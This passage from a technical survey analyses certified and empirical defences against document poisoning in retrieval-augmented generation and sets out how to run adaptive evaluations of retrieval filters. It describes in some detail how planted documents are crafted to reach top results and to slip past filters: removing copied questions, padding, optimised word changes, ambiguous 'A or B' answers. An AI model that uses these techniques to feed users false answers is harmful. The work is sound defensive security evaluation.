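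Votes don't work for free-text answers, because "Lalo Schifrin" and "Schifrin wrote it" would count as different. One version of RobustRAG therefore extracts the keywords from each answer and counts how many answers contain each keyword. It discards keywords whose count is below a cutoff, then has the model answer the question from the remaining keywords alone. The default cutoff for short answers is

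cutoff = min(0.2n, 3)

where n is the number of documents that produce an answer other than "I don't know".

To certify a test question, Xiang and colleagues count the keywords from the clean documents. Some appear often enough to survive any attack, and some are too rare for the planted documents to raise to the cutoff. The attacker controls only which of the keywords in between survive. The certification program tries every combination of these, has the model answer from each, and certifies the question if all the answers are correct. If there are more than 15 such keywords, the program counts the question as uncertified without trying the combinations.

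The other version combines token probabilities. At each step, the model calculates the probability of every possible next token from each document separately, and RobustRAG adds up each token's probabilities. A planted document can add at most 1 to any token's total. If "Lalo" has a total of 6.5 from the clean documents and the next most likely token has 1.5, one planted document cannot close the gap. For a short answer, the proof requires a large enough gap at every token.

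### What the certificate covers and costs

Xiang and colleagues certified RobustRAG against one planted document among ten, using 100 questions from each benchmark. These are the results with Llama 2:

| Benchmark | How RobustRAG combines answers | Clean accuracy, ordinary RAG | Clean accuracy, RobustRAG | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RealtimeQA, multiple choice | Vote | 79% | 78% | 69% |
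| RealtimeQA | Keywords | 61% | 64% | 34% |
| RealtimeQA | Token probabilities | 61% | 61% | 31% |
| NQ | Keywords | 57% | 56% | 31% |
| NQ | Token probabilities | 57% | 53% | 36% |

With Mistral-7B, certified accuracy was 71% on multiple choice and between 26% and 38% on the short-answer benchmarks.

A certified accuracy of 34% means that on 34 of the 100 questions, no single planted document can stop the system from giving the correct answer. RobustRAG answered another 30 correctly without an attack but could not certify them, so an attacker might be able to change those answers. In the same setting, PoisonedRAG-style documents left accuracy at 64%, so the accuracy under the best possible attack is between 34% and 64%. Only a stronger attack or a tighter proof can narrow that range.

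The certificate also depends on how the evaluator scores answers. Xiang and colleagues counted a short answer as correct if it contained the reference answer, so a reply that named both the true and the false answer would pass. Because certification requires the correct answer and the clean documents, an operator can use it to assess a system in advance but not to check whether a particular live answer is safe.

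The table shows a small loss of clean accuracy, but Shen and colleagues measured a larger one when they compared the keyword version with ReliabilityRAG. On 500 NQ questions, the keyword version lowered clean accuracy from 56% to 46% with Mistral-7B, from 58% to 51% with Llama3.2-3B and from 67% to 60% with GPT-4o-mini. They used GPT-4o to judge the answers instead of matching text, which may explain part of the difference. The keyword version scores low on short biographies because a few keywords cannot carry much detail. In Xiang and colleagues' timing tests, RobustRAG took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long as ordinary RAG.

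### When the limits are exceeded

The default cutoff protects against few planted documents. With ten documents, 0.2n is at most 2, so any word that appears in the answers from two planted documents will survive. A higher cutoff can protect against more planted documents, but it also discards more keywords from clean ones. When Xiang and colleagues varied the settings, certified accuracy fell as the number of planted documents rose, and reached zero at five out of ten.

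An attacker may need only one planted document if few clean documents answer the question. If four clean documents answer it, the planted one raises n to five and brings the cutoff to 1, so every word in its answer survives. The published pseudocode does not cover this case because it checks only keywords that appear in the clean answers. The certified figures for the keyword version are therefore valid only if the researchers' software excludes such questions.

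Jung and colleagues tested CamoDocs against the keyword version of RobustRAG, using Llama-3.1-8B and five fetched documents. On HotpotQA, CamoDocs reached an attack success rate (ASR) of 53.1%. They attribute this to the planted documents forming a majority, which breaks the assumption behind RobustRAG. About 94% of the fetched documents in this setting were planted, so the result falls outside the limits of the proof and does not contradict it.

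A majority cannot be the whole explanation, though, because CorruptRAG reached 50.5% with only one planted document. Xiang and colleagues designed RobustRAG for single-step questions, not multi-step ones like HotpotQA's. On NQ, where one document can usually answer the question, CorruptRAG's ASR was 29.5%. The cutoff may also have failed. With five documents, 0.2n is at most 1, so RobustRAG discarded no keywords if Jung and colleagues kept the default settings.

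### ReliabilityRAG's guarantee with perfect checks

ReliabilityRAG, which keeps the largest group of documents whose answers do not conflict, has a different kind of guarantee. Shen and colleagues first assume that the contradiction check is perfect: it never finds a conflict between two clean documents and always finds one between a clean document and a planted one. If fewer than half of the k documents are planted, the filter then keeps exactly the clean ones. The proof is short:

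1. No two clean documents conflict, so together they form a consistent group of more than k/2 documents.
2. A planted document conflicts with every clean one, so a consistent group that contains a planted document contains no clean ones and has fewer than k/2 members.
3. The clean documents are therefore the largest consistent group.

An NLI model can be accurate without being "perfect" in this sense. A model that correctly finds no conflict between "A or B" and "A" still breaks the second half of the assumption, so whether the assumption holds depends partly on what the attacker writes.

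### The guarantee with imperfect checks

A second theorem allows for errors. Let c be the number of clean documents, ε₁ the chance that the NLI model wrongly finds a conflict between two clean answers, and ε₂ the chance that it misses one between a clean answer and a planted one. The theorem requires that at most a fifth of the documents are planted and that

ε₁ < μ/c and ε₂ < ((1 − μ)c − 1) / ((1 + δ)ec)

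where e is about 2.718, μ is a constant between 0 and 1/2, and δ is a constant between 0 and 1. Under these conditions, the chance that the filter keeps a planted document shrinks exponentially as k grows.

If k = 20 and four documents are planted, then c = 16. With μ = 1/4, ε₁ must be below 0.25/16, or about 0.016. With δ close to zero, ε₂ must be below 11/(16e), or about 0.25. The filter can therefore miss about a quarter of the real conflicts but must raise a false alarm on fewer than one in 60 pairs of clean answers.

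The proof concerns groups of (1 − μ)c = 12 documents. The filter is safe if some group of 12 clean documents is consistent and every group of 12 that includes a planted document is inconsistent. Each false conflict shrinks the largest consistent group of clean documents by at most one, so the first condition holds if the 120 pairs of clean answers contain at most four false conflicts.

The published formulas are too loose to guarantee anything useful at this size. They limit the chance of more than four false conflicts only to 54%, and with ε₂ at 0.25, their limit on the chance of a consistent group that includes a planted document is above 100%. Calculating the same probabilities directly gives a much better result. With an error rate of 1/64 per pair, the chance of five or more false conflicts is about 4%. The chance that one of the four planted documents joins a consistent group with 11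 of the 16 clean ones is at most

4 × 4,368 × 0.25¹¹ ≈ 0.4%

where 4,368 is the number of ways to choose the 11. Groups with more planted documents add almost nothing. The filter would therefore exclude every planted document at least 95% of the time, if the assumptions hold.

The limit on ε₁ gets stricter as c rises, so fetching more documents does not automatically strengthen the guarantee. With 100 documents, 20 of them planted, the limit falls to about 0.003. The NLI model is 91% accurate on a standard test, but that test counts every kind of labelling mistake on general pairs of sentences. It therefore measures neither ε₁ nor ε₂, and the result does not establish that the model meets even the limit for 20 documents.

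Shen and colleagues also ran simulations for smaller sets, generating 5,000 random contradiction graphs for each setting. They set ε₁ to 0.05, about three times the limit in the example, and ε₂ to 0.2 or 0.4. Planted documents almost never entered the largest group until they made up about three of 10 documents or seven of 20. This suggests that the filter can tolerate more errors than the theorem allows. But the simulations, like the direct calculation above, treat errors on different pairs as independent.

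### One answer that escapes every comparison

The theorem in the main text is stated without an independence assumption, but the proof in the appendix explicitly includes one. The proof needs this assumption because it multiplies together one factor of ε₂ for each comparison that a planted document must escape. With 11 clean documents and an ε₂ of 0.25, this gives a planted document a 0.25¹¹ chance, or about one in four million, of escaping all 11 comparisons.

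An attacker can make the errors occur together. The clean documents all lead to nearly the same answer, so an ambiguous answer that does not conflict with one of them will probably not conflict with the others. Suppose an attacker's wording escapes detection in every comparison on a quarter of questions and in none on the rest. The average error rate per pair is still 0.25, but the planted document joins all the clean ones on that quarter of questions. Fetching more clean documents would not help, because the planted document would escape detection in those comparisons too.

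The theorem therefore does not cover the "A or B" attack. That attack did little harm in Shen and colleagues' test, but the protection came from the answering model, whose behaviour the theorem does not describe.

### Can an attacker obtain a majority?

All these guarantees hold only if the number of planted documents stays within a limit. Shen and colleagues rely on search engines' defences against manipulation to keep attackers within the limit. Xiang and colleagues also consider a small number of planted documents a reasonable assumption for web search.

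Neither team measured how many documents an attacker could get into real search results. Shen and colleagues took the clean documents from Google but reordered them with a reranker, because Google's excerpts often cut off important text. The ranks were therefore based on a model's relevance scores, without the other signals that a search engine uses to assess a source. Yang and colleagues' attack on rerankers shows that attackers can write documents that score well on such a model.

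In collections searched by embedding, the evidence goes against the assumed limit on poisoned documents. PoisonedRAG's documents can fill all of the top five results, and CamoDocs's documents nearly did so without copying the question. The limit is more plausible if an operator controls who can add documents or caps how many can come from one source.

ReliabilityRAG's sampling version can tolerate many planted documents if they rank low, because its guarantee depends on their share of the sampling weight. In Shen and colleagues' example, this share is 10%, so a sample of two documents is clean with probability 0.9² = 0.81. The probability that at least half of 20 samples are clean is then at least 97.9%. The overall guarantee is lower if the contradiction check that follows can also fail.

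With the weights Shen and colleagues used for 50 documents, the top result has 10% of the total weight. If the attacker holds the top two places, the guaranteed probability falls to about 62%, and with the top four the guarantee disappears. An attacker confined to the bottom of the list could hold the last 38 places before the theorem stopped applying, although the guaranteed probability would then be close to zero. Shen and colleagues tested the case that favours the defence on NQ, with planted documents at the bottom and only relevant documents above them. Their method's accuracy held up reasonably well with up to 40% of the documents planted, while RobustRAG's fell much faster.

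### Guarantees at the retrieval stage

Xiang and colleagues suggest adding a defence at retrieval to reduce the number of planted documents that reach RobustRAG. Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues (2025) propose two such defences in *RAGPart & RAGMask*. They object that RobustRAG needs several documents that can each answer the question alone, and a separate model call for each document.

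RAGPart splits every document in the collection into N fragments and embeds each fragment. It averages the embeddings of every combination of a fixed number of fragments, searches with each set of averages, and keeps the documents that appear most often in the results. If the text that makes a planted document match the question is in only a few fragments, averaging should dilute its effect.

Suppose there are five fragments, two of them poisoned, and RAGPart averages three at a time. Three of the ten possible combinations contain both poisoned fragments. Pathmanathan and colleagues assume that a combination can mislead the retriever only if it contains at least two poisoned fragments. Their proof requires the share of misleading combinations to be below 1/(a + 1), where a is the number of planted documents. A share of 3/10 is below 1/2 and 1/3 but above 1/4, so the guarantee covers one or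 two planted documents but not three.

The proof counts combinations but does not show that one poisoned fragment in a combination is harmless. If one were enough to mislead the system, nine of the ten combinations would be misleading and the guarantee would fail even for a single planted document. It would also fail if the attacker poisoned three of the five fragments, because seven combinations would contain at least two. Pathmanathan and colleagues argue that an attacker would need a fragment with an unusually long embedding to dominate the average, which a detector could notice. Such a detector would not stop an attacker who writes a whole document about the question.

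RAGMask has no comparable guarantee. It fetches more documents than the system needs, hides one short stretch of each document at a time, and measures how far the document's similarity to the question falls. If hiding a stretch causes a large fall, RAGMask removes that stretch, then ranks the documents again.

Pathmanathan and colleagues tested RAGPart and RAGMask on 512 questions, using unrelated documents altered so that the retriever would fetch them. Both methods reduced the share of questions for which this attack worked. RAGPart blocked slightly more of the attacks, while RAGMask did less harm to ordinary retrieval. But neither method can stop a false document that is naturally close to the question, such as one stating that Berlin is the capital of France. The researchers acknowledge this and argue that no defence at the retrieval stage could identify such a document.

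### What a proof can replace

When RobustRAG has correctly certified a question, an evaluator does not need to search for better attack wording, because no wording can succeed within the limit. This removes the hardest part of an adaptive evaluation. The evaluator still has to run attacks against the retriever to measure how often an attacker can exceed the limit.

Suppose RobustRAG certifies 34% of questions against one planted document, and tests suggest that an attacker can get two or more into the top ten on 20% of questions. In the worst case, all of those questions are among the certified 34%, so the system is guaranteed to answer only 34% − 20% = 14% correctly. The 14% is only as reliable as the 20%, which a better attack on the retriever could raise. On the uncertified questions, adaptive attacks are the only way to find out how much harm an attacker can do.

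ReliabilityRAG's theorem removes less of the need for testing, because one of its conditions is about mistakes that an attacker can cause. An evaluator would need to attack the NLI model to estimate ε₂, and check whether the model's errors occur together. The evaluator would also need to use attacks to test RAGPart's assumption that one poisoned fragment is harmless.

*PRA-RAG* (2026) certifies a limit on how far poisoned documents can shift the meaning of the combined evidence. A small shift could still change an answer, since replacing one name in a passage may barely change its embedding. An evaluator would still have to test whether a shift within the certified limit can produce the attacker's answer.

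## How should an adaptive evaluation of a retrieval filter be designed?

Most retrieval filters have no certificate, so operators have to judge them by how well they withstand attacks. These tests are easy to get wrong. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) observe in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that other researchers soon refute most papers proposing defences for image classifiers, and they attribute much of this to the difficulty of security evaluation. Retrieval adds a further difficulty, because a planted document must reach the top k and mislead the model as well as pass the filter. An attack can therefore fail for reasons unrelated to the filter.

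### Fix the filter, then describe the attacker

The evaluator first freezes the filter, including its thresholds, its embedding model and what it does when it has deleted every document. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye et al., 2018), which examined nine image defences, defines an adaptive attack as one that the attacker builds after the defence is complete. If the developers change the filter in response to an attack, they need a new attack to test the new version.

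Running a filter's released code is safer than rewriting it. Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, rewrote several published filters for a common test, and one seemed to delete 94.5% of clean medical documents. The fault was in their version, which they had fitted to too few documents. The corrected version deleted 3.5%.

Next comes a written statement of what the attacker knows and may plant. It should cover:

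- the filter's design, thresholds and embedding model
- the retriever and the answering model
- the clean documents that the retriever will fetch alongside the planted ones
- whether the attacker can ask questions and revise the documents
- how many documents the attacker can plant per question

Without a stated threat model, nobody can tell whether an attack failed because the filter is strong or because the evaluator withheld something a real attacker would have. By default, the attacker should know everything about the filter that is not secret. Testing a less informed attacker as well shows how much of the protection depends on secrecy. The threat model should not restrict the attacker's methods. Carlini argues in *Recommendations for Evaluating Adversarial Example Defenses* that no reasonable threat model allows an attacker a hundred steps of search but not a thousand.

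### Name the trait and remove it cheaply

The evaluator then writes down the trait the filter relies on and why an attack should need it. If the reason is hard to write, the filter probably has a weakness there. Tramèr and colleagues used a similar method to break thirteen image defences in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020). They searched each paper and then the source code for reasons the defence might still fail, and built attacks to test those ideas.

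A filter may detect a different trait from the one its designers intended, so Kumar and Sahaym measure two properties of the planted documents before running any filter. Containment is the share of planted documents that include the target question word for word. Length overlap is the share whose word count lies between the 5th and 95th percentiles for clean documents. If containment is 100%, or the planted documents have unusual lengths, near-perfect detection is no evidence that the filter responds to anything else. Of 21 published evaluations they checked, at least eight used documents containing the question, and five others used documents with a distinctive length or repeated text.

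The first attack should remove the trait the filter looks for with the smallest possible edit. Kumar and Sahaym edited PoisonedRAG's published documents only by deleting the copied question. On 40 NQ questions, their version of RAGuard, a filter by Cheng and colleagues, then missed 76% of the planted documents, up from 19%. In their small collection of about 24,000 documents, 93% of the edited ones still reached the top ten results. Anyone who has read a description of the filter could mount an attack like this, so if it works, the filter fails against even a weak attacker.

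Even a small edit can change more than one property of a document, so it needs a control. In Kumar and Sahaym's medical collection, the planted documents were much shorter than the clean ones. When they padded the planted documents with clean sentences, the share missed by a perplexity filter rose from 6% to 36%, and the share missed by RAGuard rose from zero to 52%. When they shuffled the words in the padding, both filters caught every planted document. Fluent padding lowers a document's perplexity and shuffled padding raises it, so neither version shows whether length matters to these two filters. TrustRAG's clustering stage missed 78% of the documents with fluent padding and 83% with shuffled padding, so fluency does not explain its failure.

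### Search for a stronger attack

If the simple attack fails, the evaluator needs an optimised one that also keeps the documents retrievable and persuasive. One way to state the goal is

minimise F(D), subject to R(d) ≥ r for every d in D, and A(D) ≥ a

Here D is the set of planted documents and F(D) is the suspicion score that the filter gives them. R(d) is the similarity of document d to the question, and r is the minimum similarity needed to reach the top k. A(D) is the probability that a model reading the surviving documents gives the false answer, and a is the lowest acceptable value of A(D). A search that ignored the conditions on R(d) and A(D) could succeed by producing harmless text.

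The evaluator should develop the attack on one set of questions and report results on another, since an attack tuned to particular questions may do worse on new ones. *Learning to Defend by Learning to Attack*, an image-defence paper first posted in 2018, works through Carlini and colleagues' checklist in its appendix. Two of the items it covers apply directly here: the adaptive attack should do better than every other attack, and the search should run until the attack stops improving. If the adaptive attack does worse against the filter than a static one, the search has failed and the filter remains untested.

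### Confirm that the documents evade the filter

Before measuring the attack success rate (ASR), the evaluator should check that the planted documents get past the filter. Otherwise, a low ASR could mean either that the filter caught the documents or that they passed but didn't change the model's answer. Mohanty and colleagues released a script that does this for the first check in TriShieldRAG. It scores every planted document with the defence's own code and stops the experiment unless all of them fall below the threshold.

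Clustering filters and contradiction graphs compare documents with one another, so the check has to use the whole retrieved set, including the clean documents. Requiring every document to pass is also too strict for these filters. The evaluator can instead record the share that passes, but must keep the failures when calculating the ASR. If an attacker prepares documents for 100 questions, the documents evade the filter on 60, and the model gives the false answer on 30 of those, the ASR is 30%. Leaving out the 40 failures would wrongly raise it to 50%.

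Kumar and Sahaym count an evasion only if the document is retrieved, keeps its false claim and passes the filter. The first condition made a large difference in their medical collection. After they removed the copied question and the difference in length, the retriever fetched only 18% of the planted documents, and all of those passed their own filter.

The evaluator can check whether the edits have weakened the claim by giving the model one planted document at a time. Dahal and Xiong did this with ordinary PoisonedRAG documents on NQ, planting five per question. In 91 of the 92 successful attacks, at least one document was enough by itself to make the attack succeed. If edited documents do much worse on this test, the edits have made them less persuasive.

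### Controls

An adaptive evaluation should also run each attack without the filter, because an attack that fails on an undefended system cannot test a defence. In *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge*, one of the adaptive attacks succeeded in only 1 of 96 attempts with no defence, compared with 34 of 216 for the ordinary attack. Its failure against the defended system is therefore almost no evidence about the defence. Liu and colleagues make the same point about attempts to reconstruct private documents, where a low score can reflect a weak attacker.

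An evaluation should also run the same questions without an attack, because models sometimes give the attacker's answer anyway. Dahal and Xiong searched for that answer in Llama-3-8B's replies to 100 HotpotQA questions. It appeared in 17 replies with no planted documents and in 60 with one planted document per question. For 14 of those 60 questions, the answer had also appeared without a planted document, so only 46 were new.

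**A static attack.** This shows what the filter achieves against an attacker who has not adapted, and how much adapting helps.

The evaluation should measure clean accuracy on questions the model cannot answer from memory, because TrustRAG's large losses on NeoQA did not show up on familiar benchmarks. The answers should also be short enough to mark reliably. When Dahal and Xiong used a language model to judge TrustRAG's answers to 200 clean HotpotQA questions, it could not decide whether 147 were correct.

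**Matched numbers of planted documents.** An attack that plants ten documents may beat one that plants five just because it plants more. When Chen and colleagues tested *Divide and Doubt*, they gave the attacks they compared the same questions, false answers, collection, number of planted documents and retrieval depth. A second comparison can let each attack use its best number within the attacker's limit, because planting fewer documents sometimes works better.

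### Vary the conditions

A filter can work well at one poison fraction and fail at another. Dahal and Xiong tested a detector that makes the system decline to answer when the retrieval scores contain an unusual gap. They set it to raise a false alarm on about 1% of clean questions. On HotpotQA, when one of five documents was planted, it stopped 59 of the 60 attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. When all five were planted, it stopped none of 96, probably because five similar documents leave no unusual gap.

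The evaluator can vary the poison fraction and the rank of the planted documents by assembling the retrieved sets by hand. This tests the filter in isolation, but it doesn't measure how hard it is for an attacker to reach those ranks, so the evaluation also needs tests with the real retriever.

The retriever's settings matter as well as its embedding model. Large collections usually rely on approximate search, which is fast but misses some documents. At the fastest setting that Mohanty and colleagues tried, the search found only 72% of the documents that an exhaustive search would have returned. If the search finds a share r of the relevant genuine documents and all m planted ones, they estimate the effective poison fraction as

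m / (m + r(k − m))

With one planted document, k = 5 and r = 0.72, the poison fraction is about 0.26 instead of 0.20. An operator who tunes the search for speed could therefore weaken a filter that depends on this fraction.

Testing every combination of fraction, rank, retriever and model would take too long. The evaluator can instead choose one standard setting, change one condition at a time, and then combine the changes that lower the filter's performance most.

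### Log what each stage removed

For each question, the log should record which planted and clean documents the retriever fetched, their ranks, what each stage removed, the text finally given to the model, and the model's answer. Mohanty and colleagues used a log like this to discover that a single rule accounted for nearly all of TriShieldRAG's success.

A high removal rate shows that a filter can tell planted documents from clean ones only if the retrieved set contains both. Kumar and Sahaym ran TrustRAG's released clustering code on PoisonedRAG's published documents for 100 NQ questions. When the planted documents included the copied question, the filter removed 99% of those in the top five. But on 86 questions all five documents were planted, and on 84 questions the filter left the model with no documents.

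When Kumar and Sahaym removed the copied question from the planted documents, the average number that reached the top five fell from 4.8 to 2.4. The filter removed 85% of these, but an average of 0.36 per question still reached the model, up from 0.05 before the edit.

### Report the decision the filter makes

The log includes the false positive and false negative rates at the threshold the operator would use. Of the 21 evaluations in Kumar and Sahaym's survey, 12 omitted the false positive rate. Some papers give only an AUC, which does not depend on the threshold, so a filter can keep a high AUC even when its threshold stops working. Kumar and Sahaym's own filter had an AUC of 0.95 against documents with shuffled padding but missed 98.6% of them. It missed 32% with a lower threshold that deleted 5% of clean documents. Because the miss rate depends on the threshold, two filters should be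 compared at the same false positive rate.

The definition of a successful attack matters just as much. Dahal and Xiong tested their adapted version of TrustRAG on HotpotQA with one planted document. When they searched the replies for the attacker's answer, it appeared 60 times with or without the defence. Using a language model to judge whether each reply endorsed that answer, they counted 35 endorsements without the defence and 11 with it. Many of the defended replies mentioned the false answer only to question it. In a check of 95 answers, the language model gave a definite verdict on only 69, and 64 of those verdicts matched human judgments. An evaluator who saves every answer can re-score them later by another rule.

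### Use the worst case over attacks

Averaging success rates over attacks obscures the most effective one. On HotpotQA, Jung and colleagues' check for a copied question kept the success rates of three older attacks below 12%, but CamoDocs succeeded on at least 75% of questions with the open models. The average over the four would be below 29%, but a real attacker would use CamoDocs.

An evaluator can calculate the worst case by reporting the ASR of the single best attack, or by counting a question as lost if any attack succeeds on it. Suppose attack A succeeds on questions 1 to 30 out of 100 and attack B on questions 21 to 50. The first method gives an ASR of 30%, while the second gives 50%. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* recommends the second method, which suits an attacker who can try several attacks privately and plant the best one for each question.

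The second method can also overstate the attack success rate if a model's answers vary from run to run. Ten attacks that each have a 5% chance of success will succeed at least once on about 40% of questions. To avoid this, the evaluator can pick the best attack for each question in one run and report that attack's result in a fresh run.

### How many questions are enough?

For an ASR of p on n questions, the 95% confidence interval is roughly ±1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n). Near 50%, this is about ±10 percentage points for 100 questions and ±3 for 1,000. The formula fails when there are no successes, because the interval then has zero width. If the true ASR is p, the chance of no successes in n questions is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 3% and n = 100, this is about 5%, so an attack that fails on all 100 questions could still have a true ASR of 3%.

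Repeating the same questions helps much less than adding new ones. The variance of the measured ASR is

B/n + W/(nm)

where m is the number of runs, B is the variance between questions and W is the average variance between runs of the same question. Take B = 0.20 and W = 0.05 as an invented example. One run of 100 questions gives a standard error of 5.0 points. Five runs of those questions reduce it only to 4.6, while one run of 500 questions reduces it to 2.2 for the same number of answers. A standard deviation across runs reflects only W.

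Both kinds of variation affect very small tests. In a pilot with ten questions, Mohanty and colleagues got success rates of 50%, 50% and 60% in one set of runs, then 40%, 40% and 70% on identical inputs.

For a paired comparison on the same questions, suppose the filter prevents P successful attacks and introduces J new ones. The standard error of the change in ASR is then

√(P + J − (P − J)²/n) / n

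If a filter prevents 20 attacks out of 100 and introduces 5, cutting the ASR from 60% to 45%, the interval for the 15-point reduction is about ±9 points. With separate sets of questions it would be about ±14. Dahal and Xiong's adapted TrustRAG prevented 20 and introduced 20 when they searched for the attacker's answer, so the net change was zero, with an interval of about ±12 points. Reporting P and J separately shows that the defence changed 40 results, which can't be seen from the overall ASR alone.

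These formulas assume independent questions. Dahal and Xiong calculated their intervals by resampling whole groups of ten questions, because the questions in each group shared planted documents.

### A plan for testing TrustRAG

The attacker in this plan knows TrustRAG's published code, both clustering thresholds, the filter's embedding model and the retriever, but not which clean documents the retriever will fetch. The attacker can plant up to five documents per question.

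The standard setting uses 1,000 HotpotQA questions, k = 5 and one open model. The evaluator runs each condition below with no defence, with clustering alone, and with clustering followed by the model's self-check.

| Condition | Planted per question | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0 | Measure clean accuracy, clean documents removed and unprompted false answers |
| Original PoisonedRAG | 5 | Provide a static baseline |
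| PoisonedRAG without the copied question | 5 | Test the simplest change |
| Varied wording | 5 | Evade the word-overlap test |
| Randomly changed words | 5 | Act as a placebo for the optimised attack |
| Words chosen to spread the embeddings | 5 | Evade the similarity test |
| CorruptRAG | 1 | Avoid forming a group at all |

TrustRAG calls the model three times per question with the self-check and once without it. The seven conditions therefore require 7 × 1,000 × (1 + 1 + 3) = 35,000 model calls. Mohanty and colleagues used about 20,000 for TriShieldRAG, so a small team can carry out the plan.

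Before making these calls, the evaluator runs the clustering stage on a separate set of questions and revises the two evasive attacks until most of their retrieved documents pass. This step takes fairly little compute because the clustering stage does not call the answering model.

The evaluation should also measure clean accuracy on NeoQA. Smaller tests can then vary the number of planted documents, their ranks, k, the retriever and the model. Using 300 questions per test would be enough to detect large changes, since the confidence interval for a rate near 50% is about ±6 points.

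If the spread-out documents pass clustering but the full system's ASR stays low, the self-check is responsible for the low ASR, and the evaluator should repeat the attack on NeoQA, where the self-check has little knowledge to use. If the randomly changed documents pass clustering as often as the spread-out ones, the attacker does not need optimisation. If the spread-out documents pass but rarely reach the top five, the filter may still be useful, because evading it weakens the attack.

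### Objections to adaptive testing

Many filters have public code, and an attacker may need little more than feedback on which documents pass. Kumar and Sahaym attacked their own filter by removing the cues it relied on, then changing words using at most 500 yes-or-no replies per document about whether it had passed. The share of planted documents that got through rose from 3% to 98%. A filter that fails against an attacker who knows every threshold might still work in practice, because few real attackers will know that much. This is more likely with private collections, where an outsider cannot see the neighbouring documents, so an evaluator should also try replacing those documents after the attack has been optimised.

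Optimised attacks also take a lot of computing time to test. At 32 minutes per question, preparing CamoDocs documents for 1,000 questions would take one graphics processor about 22 days. That rate would do little to deter an attacker with a single valuable target, but testers can avoid much of the computation by starting with the simplest attack. A change of formatting that needed no optimisation defeated TriShieldRAG. Kumar and Sahaym's main experiments took about 36 hours of processor time and used no graphics processor.

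A failed attack proves little, because a better one may exist. Testing cannot rule this out, but a failure is more informative if the evaluator shows that the attack works without the filter and that further search no longer improves it. The evaluator can also run the same search against a deliberately weakened filter, such as one with a very lenient threshold. If that fails too, the search is probably at fault. A fair conclusion would describe the attacker and the effort spent, and give the upper limit of the interval, instead of calling the filter robust.

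Publishing a working attack could help someone use it. Kumar and Sahaym limit this risk by releasing planted text only for public benchmark questions, and they did not probe live systems or add anything to other people's collections. They argue that protection should come from verified sources, not from hiding how a filter works. They also say that responsible disclosure does not apply because they ran every defence themselves. That argument is less convincing for TrustRAG and RAGDefender, because they tested the released code and operators may be using it. Telling the maintainers before publication would take little effort and give them time to warn users. Withholding the attack would leave operators relying on results that nobody else can check.
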